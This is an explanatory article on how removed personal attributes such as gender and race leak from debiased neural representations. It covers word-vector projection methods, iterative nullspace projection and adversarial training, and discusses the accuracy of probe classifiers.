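# Leakage of removed personal attributes from debiased neural representations

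## What it means to remove an attribute, and how a leak is measured

A neural network that processes a CV, a photograph or a medical scan turns it into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and uses that list to compute its answer. The person's gender, race, age or medical history can often be inferred from these numbers, even if nobody entered that information. Since the early 2010s, researchers have developed erasure methods, which aim to remove such an attribute by changing the representation. Others have trained new classifiers on the changed representations and recovered much of the information that was supposed to be removed. Recovering an attribute at better than chance is called leakage.

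### A CV screener without a gender field

A company might use a network to sort job applications. One part of the network, the encoder, converts the text of each CV, x, into a representation h of perhaps 300 numbers. A small classifier then uses h to predict the task label y, which is whether a recruiter would invite the applicant to interview. The training examples are the company's past decisions. The attribute Z that the company wants to keep out is gender, and the application form has no box for it. This notation is close to that of *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018). In several other papers, Z stands for the representation and S for the attribute.

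Removing a protected attribute from a CV achieves little, because the rest of the CV contains proxies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) defines these as features that correlate with a protected attribute. A proxy can be a single feature, such as a first name, or a combination, such as a browsing history. In 2018, Amazon drew criticism for a screening tool that reportedly rated men's CVs above women's, even though gender was not an explicit input. According to *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021), the model had learned from past hiring that the company was more likely to hire men, and it could distinguish men's CVs from women's by their wording, because men more often wrote "executed" and "captured".

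The job site Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in September 2021. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, inferred the missing entries from first names where possible, using name frequencies among about 600,000 users who had stated a gender. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early theoretical paper on discrimination by algorithms, uses the term redundant encoding for cases like this, where other data reveal a missing attribute. It gives the example of Facebook, where deleting the fields for a user's sex and for interest in men or women would almost surely not hide a user's homosexuality, because months or years of online activity carry the same information.

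Removing proxies one at a time can reduce a leak only slowly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that half the applicants are women, and that some hobby appears on 60% of women's CVs and 20% of men's. Guessing "woman" when the hobby appears and "man" otherwise is right for 70% of applicants. With five clues of that strength, independent of one another among women and among men, the best possible guess is right about 83% of the time. Deleting one of the five lowers that to 82%.

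### Independence as the goal

Erasure would succeed completely if h were statistically independent of Z. That means the representations of women's CVs and those of men's follow the same distribution:

P(h | Z = woman) = P(h | Z = man)

Looking at h would then leave an observer's estimate of the applicant's gender exactly where it stood before.

Every decision based on h alone inherits this property. A screening rule is a region in the space of representations, and the company invites the applicants whose h falls inside it. If the two distributions are identical, the same share of women and of men falls inside any region the company chooses. *10 Years of Fair Representations*, a review of the field by Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), notes that once one layer of a network is independent of the attribute, so is the network's output. The guarantee no longer holds if the company combines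 h with the applicant's postcode, even if the postcode by itself is uninformative about gender, because two signals that reveal nothing separately may reveal something together.

Equal invitation rates for the two groups are called demographic parity, or statistical parity, and it is contestable whether they make a decision fair. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) note in *Learning Fair Representations*, the paper that founded this line of research, that an employer could satisfy parity and still discriminate by deliberately interviewing unqualified members of the protected group, expecting them to fail. Requiring parity can also reduce accuracy. If recruiters invited men more often than women in the past, y depends on gender, so no representation that predicts y perfectly can be independent of Z.

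A weaker goal avoids the conflict. It requires h to be independent of Z among applicants who share a task label, so that h has the same distribution for invited women as for invited men, and likewise for rejected women and men. Conditional leakage is the information h carries about Z beyond what y already provides. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) connects the choice between the two goals to the choice of training data. Removing the attribute across all examples aims at demographic parity, while removing it only among examples with a positive label aims at equality of opportunity, under which qualified people from both groups have the same chance of a favourable decision.

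Mutual information, written I(h;Z), measures how far a representation falls short of independence. In plain words, it is the average amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z. The formula compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated:

I(h;Z) = Σ p(h,z) log₂ [ p(h,z) / (p(h) p(z)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, with an integral over h where h is continuous. Under independence, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm and the total are 0. With equal numbers of women and men, the maximum is one bit, reached when h shows with certainty whether a person is a woman or a man. The hobby in the calculation above carries only about 0.12 bits but allows 70% accuracy, so a leak that is small in bits can still matter in practice.

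Processing cannot add information about Z. The encoder computes h from x and nothing else, so anything that h reveals about gender was already in the CV:

I(h;Z) ≤ I(x;Z)

By the data-processing inequality, h cannot carry more information about gender than the raw text does. This holds for every encoder, including one that adds random noise. Likewise, the screener's decision cannot carry more information about gender than h does. The inequality sets only an upper limit, so an encoder may preserve all of the text's information about gender or none of it. Gender can also be easier to read from h than from the raw text, since an encoder can gather clues scattered over two pages into a handful of numbers.

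### Present, extractable, used

Discussions of leakage often conflate three questions about the screener. One is whether h contains any information about gender. This depends on the joint distribution of h and Z, and the answer is yes whenever I(h;Z) exceeds zero.

Another question is whether a particular attacker can extract the information. An attacker is a classifier trained on finished representations to recover the attribute, and its success depends on its type, the number of labelled examples it has and its computing time. In the extreme case, a company encrypts each CV with a fixed secret key. The encrypted text still determines everything in the original, but an outsider without the key can extract practically none of it. Cerrato and colleagues make a milder version of this point, that an encoder can leave the mutual information unchanged while moving the two groups' representations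 closer together, which makes them harder for a classifier to separate.

An attacker can recover gender from h even if the screener doesn't use it to decide whom to invite, because the final classifier may give no weight to the part of h that carries gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of gender in machine-written German CVs. They treat recoverable information as a precondition for bias later in the hiring process and warn against reading it as direct evidence of discrimination. Testing whether the screener uses gender requires examining its decisions, for instance by changing the name on a CV and comparing the scores, or by altering h and checking whether the invitations change.

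If the information is absent from the representation h, no attacker can extract it from h, and no decision based on h alone can depend on it. But if one attacker fails, the information may still be there for a better attacker to extract.

### How researchers measure a leak

To test for a leak, researchers usually freeze the trained encoder, compute h for people whose gender they know, train an attacker to predict gender from h, and measure how often it is right. They call the same kind of classifier a probe when they want to find out what a representation contains and have no hostile party in mind.

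An adversary and an attacker both predict Z from h, but they are trained at different times. The adversary is trained alongside the encoder, which adjusts until the adversary fails. Because training aims for this failure, it is weak evidence that gender has gone. The attacker is trained afterwards, on representations that no longer change. In Elazar and Goldberg's set-up, it has access only to these vectors, not to the encoder or the original text.

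Researchers score the attacker on held-out data, which it did not see in training, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples. Leininger and colleagues generated many CVs from each applicant profile under different names, so they kept all the CVs from one profile on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. Otherwise the attacker could have learned the peculiarities of single profiles.

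Accuracy means little without the chance level, which is 50% only if the groups are equal in size. In the census dataset that Beutel and colleagues used, 67% of the people are men, so a program that always answers "man" is right 67% of the time without any information about the individual. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) does not depend on the proportions of the groups. It is the probability that the attacker's score ranks a randomly chosen positive, say a woman, above a randomly chosen negative, a man, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Sample size also matters, because with 1,000 held-out people in balanced groups, the standard error of a chance-level accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, and an accuracy of 51% would be no evidence of a leak.

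Ceccon and colleagues apply the same measure to the input features. They train a classifier to predict the attribute from all the other features and use its AUROC to quantify the joint strength of the proxies. Comparing this AUROC with an attacker's AUROC on h gives a rough idea of how much harder the encoder has made it to recover the attribute.

A correlation between the task label and the attribute can itself produce a leak. If most of the invited applicants in the test data are men, an attacker can use h to predict who was invited, guess "man" for those applicants, and beat chance without finding any other trace of gender. Elazar and Goldberg guard against this by training and testing their attackers on data in which each task label has equal numbers from both groups. Any accuracy above chance on this balanced data is conditional leakage.

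A failed attack supports a claim only about attackers of that kind. Guardedness means that no predictor in a stated class can recover the attribute. An attribute may be guarded against linear predictors, which only add up the numbers in h with fixed weights, but still be recoverable by a small neural network. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) gives a guarantee that also depends on the class. If a decision rule belongs to a given class of classifiers, the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions cannot exceed what the best classifier in that class achieves at telling the groups apart.

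With groups of equal size, if the best classifier in the class recovers gender with accuracy a, the invitation rates for women and men can differ by at most 2a − 1. An accuracy of 55% caps the difference at 10 percentage points, and 70% caps it at 40. Any classifier that researchers actually train gives only a lower limit on the best accuracy, so the true cap may be higher than the measured one. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) addresses this problem by adding noise to the representation, with the aim of guarantees that also cover adversaries outside the class used in training. A review of the field, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), lists certifying such representations as an open problem for auditors and regulators, since the benefit depends heavily on how much of the association is gone.

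### Two motives and a short history

People want attributes removed for fairness and for privacy. Edwards and Storkey address both aims: a decision should not favour one group, and a third party who receives the data should not learn what the sender meant to withhold, such as a licence plate in a photo or a doctor's annotation on an X-ray. A later paper, *Privacy for Fairness* (2024), pursues both aims with one encoder. But the two aims require different standards of proof. A company that controls its own screener mainly needs to know how that screener behaves to judge its fairness. When the aim is privacy, the sender cannot control what the recipient will try, so guardedness against a weak class of predictors gives little assurance.

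Zemel and colleagues wanted fair decisions, so they divided the work between an impartial party, which builds the representation, and a vendor, which may use only that representation to make decisions. Their encoder describes each person by a set of probabilities, one for each of several reference points in the data, called prototypes. Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors: the difference between the two groups' average probabilities, the error in reconstructing the original record, and the error in predicting the task label. They hoped that the representation would make any classification algorithm fair, but they proved equal treatment only for a vendor whose score is a weighted sum of the probabilities. In that case, equal average probabilities give both groups the same average score.

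The adversary came from work on adapting image classifiers to new kinds of pictures. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted classifiers trained on one kind, such as synthetic images, to work on another. They trained the encoder against a classifier that distinguished the two kinds, using a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the training signal passed back to the encoder. A longer paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), developed the method. Inspired by this work, Edwards and Storkey replaced the image domain with gender or race, but they alternated training steps between encoder and adversary instead of reversing gradients. They trace the underlying idea to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. By 2017 Beutel and colleagues were applying gradient reversal to gender, and Elazar and Goldberg used it on text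 a year later. Other methods leave the encoder unchanged and edit the finished vectors by geometric projection.

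## Gender in word vectors after projection

Some of the best-documented failures of erasure involve vectors that represent words rather than people. A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from which words occur near one another in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers usually scale every vector to length 1 and measure the similarity of two words by the inner product of their vectors, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The inner product is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

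Differences between word vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can solve analogies by arithmetic. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues showed that the same arithmetic produces the stereotype in their title. They used vectors trained on Google News articles with the popular word2vec algorithm.

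A CV screener that builds its representation from word vectors takes in the gender associations of words like "receptionist" or "captain" in an applicant's history. Here the attribute Z is a word's gender association, which researchers label by checking whether the word's original vector lies towards "he" or towards "she". An attacker that recovers Z therefore recovers the word's former position between "he" and "she". This position is only a rough guide to what people think. For occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.51 between it and crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is.

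### Subtracting one direction

The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues first estimates a gender direction, a vector g of length 1 that points from male to female. A single pair of words gives a poor estimate, because "man" can also mean humankind or serve as a verb. So they took ten pairs, including she/he and daughter/son, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and computed the direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences.

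The next step, neutralising, removes each neutral word's component along g and rescales what is left to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Words such as "queen" and "father" are gendered by definition and keep their gender component. The researchers chose 218 such words with the help of dictionary definitions, then used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the Google News vectors.

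The last step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as she/he. It replaces the components of the two vectors perpendicular to the gender direction g with their average, and makes the components along g equal and opposite. Every neutralised word is then equally close to "she" and "he".

In a small example with invented vectors, each word has three coordinates. The first is the word's position along the gender direction, with positive values for female.

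| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.28, 0.77, 0.58) | (0, 0.80, 0.60) |
| captain | (−0.28, 0, 0.96) | (0, 0, 1) |
| she | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | (0.65, 0.72, 0.24) |
| he | (−0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | (−0.65, 0.72, 0.24) |

"Nurse" starts with a gender component of 0.28 and a similarity of 0.94 to "she" and 0.45 to "he". Neutralising it subtracts the gender component, leaving (0, 0.96, 0), and divides by the length, 0.96, to give (0, 1, 0). Its similarity is then 0.80 to "she" and 0.64 to "he". A gap remains because the pronouns also differ in their other coordinates. Equalising gives both pronouns the averages of those coordinates, 0.72 and 0.24, so "nurse" has a similarity of 0.72 to each.

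Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies to she/he from the real vectors before and after the procedure and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. A majority judged 19% of the original analogies and 6% of the new ones to be stereotyped. For the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to", the original vectors gave "nurse" and the edited ones "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed. A softer version of the procedure, designed to change the vectors less, removed less of the bias.

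The procedure sets the component along g to zero, so the erasure is perfect by that measure. But the researchers had also found what they called indirect bias, an association between two neutral words that stems from gender. Before the edit, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After the edit, "receptionist" dropped down the list of occupations nearest to "softball". They called this example promising but said indirect bias was hard to quantify without a ground truth.

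### Stereotyped words still cluster

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much of the association survived in the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had edited and in a second set from GN-GloVe (Zhao and colleagues, 2018). GN-GloVe trains new vectors instead of editing old ones. It changes the objective of GloVe, another algorithm for learning word vectors, so that gender information collects in the last coordinate, which users can drop. It also pushes the remaining coordinates of neutral words to be at right angles to a gender direction.

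Gonen and Goldberg removed the words that are gendered by definition, which left 26,189 words in the first set and 47,698 in the second. They then took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as measured in the original vectors, and used a clustering algorithm to sort their edited vectors into two groups by closeness alone. The groups matched the original gender labels for 92.5% of the words, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the association had been removed.

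In another experiment, the researchers examined each word's nearest neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The researchers computed the share of each word's neighbours that had originally leaned male, and correlated this share with the word's original bias. They repeated the calculation for a list of professions.

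They also trained an attacker, a classifier meant to predict each word's original gender label from its edited vector. They trained it on 1,000 words drawn at random from the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries between groups.

| Test | Projection: before | Projection: after | GN-GloVe: before | GN-GloVe: after |
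|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Attacker's accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

A further test measured whether female first names, such as Amy and Lisa, were closer than male ones to words for family rather than career, and to words for the arts rather than mathematics or science. All of these associations remained statistically significant in both sets of vectors, though the arts-versus-science association was only just significant in the projected vectors (p = 0.0467).

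The clustering test covers extreme cases, such as "breastfeeding" and "burly", which are among the most biased words. Their meanings are tied to sex or physique, so it would be surprising if they had scattered at random. The attacker's result is harder to dismiss because it involves 5,000 words, about a fifth of the vocabulary in the projected set.

### Why the neighbourhoods survive

Words with similar gender associations stay close after projection mostly because their gender components are small. Before rescaling, removing the gender direction g lowers the inner product of two words w and v by (w·g)(v·g), the product of those components. For 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average component size of 0.08. Two occupations with that component lose only 0.0064 from their inner product, so a pair like "receptionist" and "softball" can lose most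 of its similarity only if that similarity was already small.

The invented vectors behave the same way. Projection lowers the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" from 0.82 to 0.80 and raises the similarity between "nurse" and "captain" from −0.08 to 0. "Receptionist" moves closer to "captain", from 0.47 to 0.60, but is still closer to "nurse".

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Null It Out* that a projection changes the distance between two words by at most the difference between their components along the removed direction. Two equally female-biased words have the same component, so the distance between them does not change. Projection brings the male and female groups closer together along one axis and leaves the arrangement within each group almost intact.

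The groups also differ along other axes. Training places "nurse" near "caregiver" because they occur in similar sentences, and the effect of those sentences spreads over many coordinates, so the component along g reflects only part of it. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

"Nurse" ought to be near "caregiver" because the jobs are related. Bolukbasi and colleagues say much the same of "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are similar for good reasons. The neighbour test cannot separate gender from meaning, and a method that brought its correlation to zero might have to break up groups of related words. The neighbour correlations are therefore weak evidence that erasure failed. Even so, a CV screener that gives higher scores for some male-stereotyped words can do the same for others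 with similar vectors, whatever made them similar. Gonen and Goldberg consider this a more likely source of discrimination than the analogies that had made word vectors notorious.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues, a team that included Gonen and Goldberg, responded with a method that learns which directions to remove. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) takes vectors with labels for the attribute and repeats a short cycle:

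1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z. Apart from a constant, its score for a vector x is w·x, where w is a list of weights, here scaled to length 1.
2. Project every vector onto the nullspace of w, which is the set of vectors for which w·x = 0. The formula is x′ = x − (w·x)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and go back to step 2. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

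INLP's projection is the same operation as neutralising, without the rescaling, but INLP chooses the direction that best predicts the label at each iteration.

One round of projection makes the first classifier useless, because every word now gets the same score. A new classifier can still use what remains. In the invented example, the second coordinate still separates "nurse" (1) and "receptionist" (0.80) from "captain" (0) after the first coordinate is removed. A 300-dimensional space can hold many such partial clues, and each round removes only one dimension when the attribute has two values.

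Ravfogel and colleagues used GloVe vectors of the 150,000 most common words. They labelled the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral ones, then ran 35 rounds of projection. A linear SVM could tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before projection and 49.3% after it, which is chance. The two groups also stopped forming separate clusters, as a score for the overlap between clusters and gender labels fell from 100% to 0.31%. The associations between first names and stereotyped words lost statistical significance, although a test on such short word lists could miss a weak association.

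Removing learned directions hid gender from a linear classifier better than removing hand-picked ones. The classifier's accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions, but 80.7% after the removal of ten directions taken from word pairs such as she/he and mother/father.

Ravfogel and colleagues then tried nonlinear attackers. A small neural network with one hidden layer recovered the gender label with 85.0% accuracy from vectors on which every linear classifier had failed. An RBF-kernel SVM, the type of attacker Gonen and Goldberg had used a year earlier, performed at chance. If Ravfogel and colleagues had repeated only that earlier attack, they would have had good grounds to report that gender was gone. They describe the neural network's success as expected, since INLP aims only to guard against linear classifiers.

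The neighbourhoods changed less than the clusters. Across the list of professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that "chemist" may count as male-biased by this measure merely because it lies near other scientific words that were male-biased before projection.

### A single projection on the group means

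INLP's many rounds suggested that gender is spread over a large number of directions. Ravfogel and colleagues put the figure at dozens to hundreds. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, showed that most of those rounds were unnecessary on the same word vectors. Their method, mean projection, averages the vectors of the female-biased words, averages those of the male-biased words, and removes the direction that connects the two averages:

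w = μ(female) − μ(male)

After this projection, the two groups have the same mean, so any linear classifier gives both the same average score. A threshold can still separate the groups if their scores are distributed differently, but in practice accuracy fell almost to chance. With two groups, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to 50.6% after one projection, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. With neutral words as a third group, projecting out two difference vectors reduced accuracy to 34.2%, where chance is 33.3%, while INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%.

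The mean difference works better than the he–she direction because it also includes every other average difference between the two groups. In the invented example, subtracting "captain" from the average of "nurse" and "receptionist" gives (0.56, 0.86, −0.67), and most of that vector lies outside the first coordinate. INLP's directions are inefficient because a linear SVM maximizes the gap between two groups, so its direction depends mostly on the words at the edges of the groups rather than the many in the interior.

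| Measure | INLP, 35 rounds | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network's accuracy in recovering gender | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| Nearest neighbours changed, random words | 43 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| Nearest neighbours changed, first names | 56 of 66 | 24 of 66 |

INLP's one apparent advantage was that it raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements on SimLex-999, a standard set of word pairs, from 0.373 to 0.489. Its inventors were puzzled and guessed that gender had been distorting the similarities. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this idea by following one mean projection with 34 random projections, which raised the correlation to 0.478 on average. Thirty-five random projections with no debiasing gave 0.447, so the improvement came mostly from having fewer dimensions. Random projections after a mean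 projection also reproduced most of INLP's further gains on the tests with first names. The researchers found no evidence that the later rounds of INLP remove subtler traces of gender.

A known weakness of mean projection is that a few outlying words can pull a group's average away from most of its members. Haghighatkhah and colleagues offer a variant based on a multidimensional median. It guarantees a minimum number of errors for any linear classifier, but computing it exactly in 300 dimensions is impractical. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) point out in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that equal group means also appear in the theory behind LEACE, a later linear method.

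### Adversaries and nonlinear methods

After any of these projections, a neural network can still recover the label more than 80% of the time. Adversarial training might do better, because it can reshape the whole space instead of deleting directions. Gonen and Goldberg doubted this, noting that an existing adversarial method for word vectors relied on the same he–she definition of bias. They expected similar results but said they had not checked.

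Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, ran the check on a very small scale, with vectors for 1,312 words trained on Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. After 750 passes of ordinary training, Kenna ran another 750 with an adversary trained to predict each word's position on the he–she line from its vector, and penalised vectors that made this prediction more accurate. Clustering accuracy was 99.4% for the original vectors, 88.9% after projection and 66% after adversarial training. The neighbour correlation fell from 0.884 to 0.693 after projection and to 0.431 after adversarial training.

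These reductions are larger than those from projection, but they are hard to interpret. Kenna did not measure whether the new vectors still represented meaning well, and vectors scrambled by training would also cluster poorly. The adversarial vectors also had twice as much training as the vectors they were compared with. Kenna did not train a new classifier to predict gender from the finished vectors, so the experiment does not show how much gender information a classifier could have recovered.

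*MDR Cluster-Debias* (Du and Joseph, 2020) presents a nonlinear procedure designed to break up the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found. The procedure clearly outperformed earlier methods on a range of tests of the vectors themselves, but it only slightly reduced gender bias in the results when a program used the vectors for a practical task. The tests evidently did not detect some of the ways the vectors carry gender.

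Researchers still use gender in GloVe vectors as a benchmark. Saillenfest and Lemberger included 21,996 of these vectors in their experiments and described nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), Simai, Ravfogel (INLP's first author) and Shaham write that earlier nonlinear methods leave it unclear whether an attribute has been removed or is only harder to recover.

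## Race, gender and age in tweets after adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the encoder while it is still learning its task, whereas projection edits vectors that a network has already produced. Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial training on tweets in 2018. By the end of training, their adversaries predicted an author's race, gender or age no better than chance. New classifiers of the same design then recovered all three from the finished representations.

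### Two losses and a flipped sign

Adversarial training runs three networks at once: the encoder, a task classifier that predicts y from h, and an adversary that predicts Z from h. The loss for each prediction is usually the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability assigned to the correct answer. An adversary that assigns a probability of 50% to each of two groups has a loss of 1 bit. If it always assigns 90% to the correct group, its loss is about 0.15 bits.

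The task classifier and the adversary each learn to lower their own loss. The encoder learns to lower a combination of the two:

L(task) − λ L(adversary)

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective improves when the adversary performs badly. The weight λ sets how much this counts relative to accuracy on the task.

Training software normally lowers one loss for every part of a network. It computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and moves each weight in the opposite direction. Here the adversary's loss has to go down for the adversary and up for the encoder. The gradient reversal layer of Ganin and Lempitsky makes this possible with ordinary software. It sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights of its own to learn. On the forward pass it hands h to the adversary unchanged, and on the backward pass it multiplies the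 gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder. With a learning rate μ, the encoder's weights θ and the adversary's weights φ change as follows:

θ ← θ − μ [ ∂L(task)/∂θ − λ ∂L(adversary)/∂θ ]

φ ← φ − μ ∂L(adversary)/∂φ

Suppose that increasing one of the encoder's weights would raise the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the encoder's combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training increases the weight, which makes the adversary's predictions worse but also makes the task predictions slightly worse. With λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so training decreases the weight.

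*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* uses a second convention, in which the gradient reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and λ weights the adversary's loss instead. The encoder's update is the same, but under plain gradient descent a small λ also slows the adversary's learning.

### What a failed adversary proves

For a fixed encoder, let p(z|h) be the true probability of group z given h, and q(z|h) the probability that the adversary assigns. The adversary's expected loss has two parts:

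L(adversary) = H(Z|h) + D

H(Z|h) is the uncertainty about Z that would remain for a perfect reader of h. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which is the extra loss that the adversary incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. D is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The best possible adversary therefore outputs the true probabilities, as Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, also show. Its loss is:

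min L(adversary) = H(Z|h) = H(Z) − I(h;Z)

The entropy H(Z) depends only on the sizes of the groups and is 1 bit for two equal groups. An encoder that maximizes the best adversary's loss therefore minimizes the mutual information I(h;Z), which is the theoretical justification for adversarial training.

With any other adversary, D is positive, and rearranging the terms gives:

H(Z) − L(adversary) = I(h;Z) − D ≤ I(h;Z)

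The adversary's loss gives only a lower bound on the information left in the representation h. If the two groups are equal in size and the loss is 1 bit, the bound is zero, which every representation satisfies. *TEMPER* (2026), a paper on face recognition, applies the same reasoning to attackers. Accuracy above chance proves that some information remains, but accuracy at chance again gives only a bound of zero.

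An adversary can fail to detect a group difference in h because it is too small a model, or because the encoder keeps changing and the adversary lags behind. In an extreme case, the first coordinate of h is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the adversary has learned this rule. If the encoder flips the sign, the adversary misclassifies everyone, although h reveals the group as clearly as before. Once the adversary has learned the new rule, the encoder can flip the sign back. The adversary's accuracy could average 50% indefinitely while the mutual information between h and the group stays at its maximum of 1 bit.

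Ganin and Lempitsky stated that the adversary's loss measures the difference between two distributions only if the adversary is trained optimally. The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes networks of unlimited capacity and enough training time. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) attribute errors in adversarial methods partly to adversaries that never reach the minimum loss. They instead proposed a penalty that bounds the mutual information from above. In their comparison on census records, a classifier recovered the attribute with 88.8% accuracy from representations made by the method of Xie and colleagues, and with 77.6% accuracy from their own. Always guessing the larger group gives 67.5%.

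Xie and colleagues also point out that the encoder can discard the attribute without losing accuracy only if the attribute is irrelevant to the task. Otherwise, λ determines how much accuracy is lost. Elazar and Goldberg's main experiments tested the easier case, in which the attribute is irrelevant.

### Recovering what the adversary could not find

Elazar and Goldberg used two collections of tweets because they knew of no suitable public data on credit scoring or hiring, which they would have preferred to study. The race labels came from DIAL, a corpus of 59.2 million tweets whose compilers had inferred each label from the author's location and the words in the tweet. Elazar and Goldberg kept only labels with a probability above 80%, and treated African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for black and white authors. Strictly speaking, an attacker on these data therefore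 recovers a dialect label. For gender and age (18–34 or 35 and over), they used PAN16, which has up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users. Annotators had labeled these users by looking up their LinkedIn profiles.

Each encoder learned one of two tasks. In the sentiment task, it predicted whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, which the researchers had deleted. In the mention task, it predicted whether a tweet had addressed another user, after the researchers had deleted the user names. Each attribute had about 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets. Every combination of task label and group was equally common, so any accuracy above 50% in predicting the group was conditional leakage.

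The encoder was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. The final summary, a list of 300 numbers, was h. The adversary and the attacker were identical small networks with one hidden layer.

| Encoder's task | Attribute | Accuracy when trained directly for the attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker after adversarial training |
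|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in every case. For race in the sentiment task, it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the training data, while the attacker reached 56.0% on the same tweets. The attacker learned from representations of the tweets the adversary had trained on, which Elazar and Goldberg regard as the hardest conditions for the attacker.

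Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's above-chance accuracy in predicting race from the sentiment encoder, but only 1.6 of 10.1 percentage points for gender. In the mention task, a decision rule that followed the attacker's race predictions would still select one group 26 percentage points more often than the other.

Real data are rarely balanced, so Elazar and Goldberg also skewed the training set so that one group wrote most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones. They kept the attackers' data balanced. Without adversarial training, attackers could predict race from the sentiment encoder's representations with 73.5% accuracy, up from 64.5% with the balanced training set. Adversarial training reduced this to 60.6%.

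### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Because a weak adversary might explain the leakage, Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen it. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied λ between 0.5 and 5, and trained against several adversaries at once, each with a different random start, hoping that each would pick up a different clue. The table gives the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from the sentiment encoder, and gender and age from the mention encoders.

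| Training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best of five larger adversaries | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best of five other values of λ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

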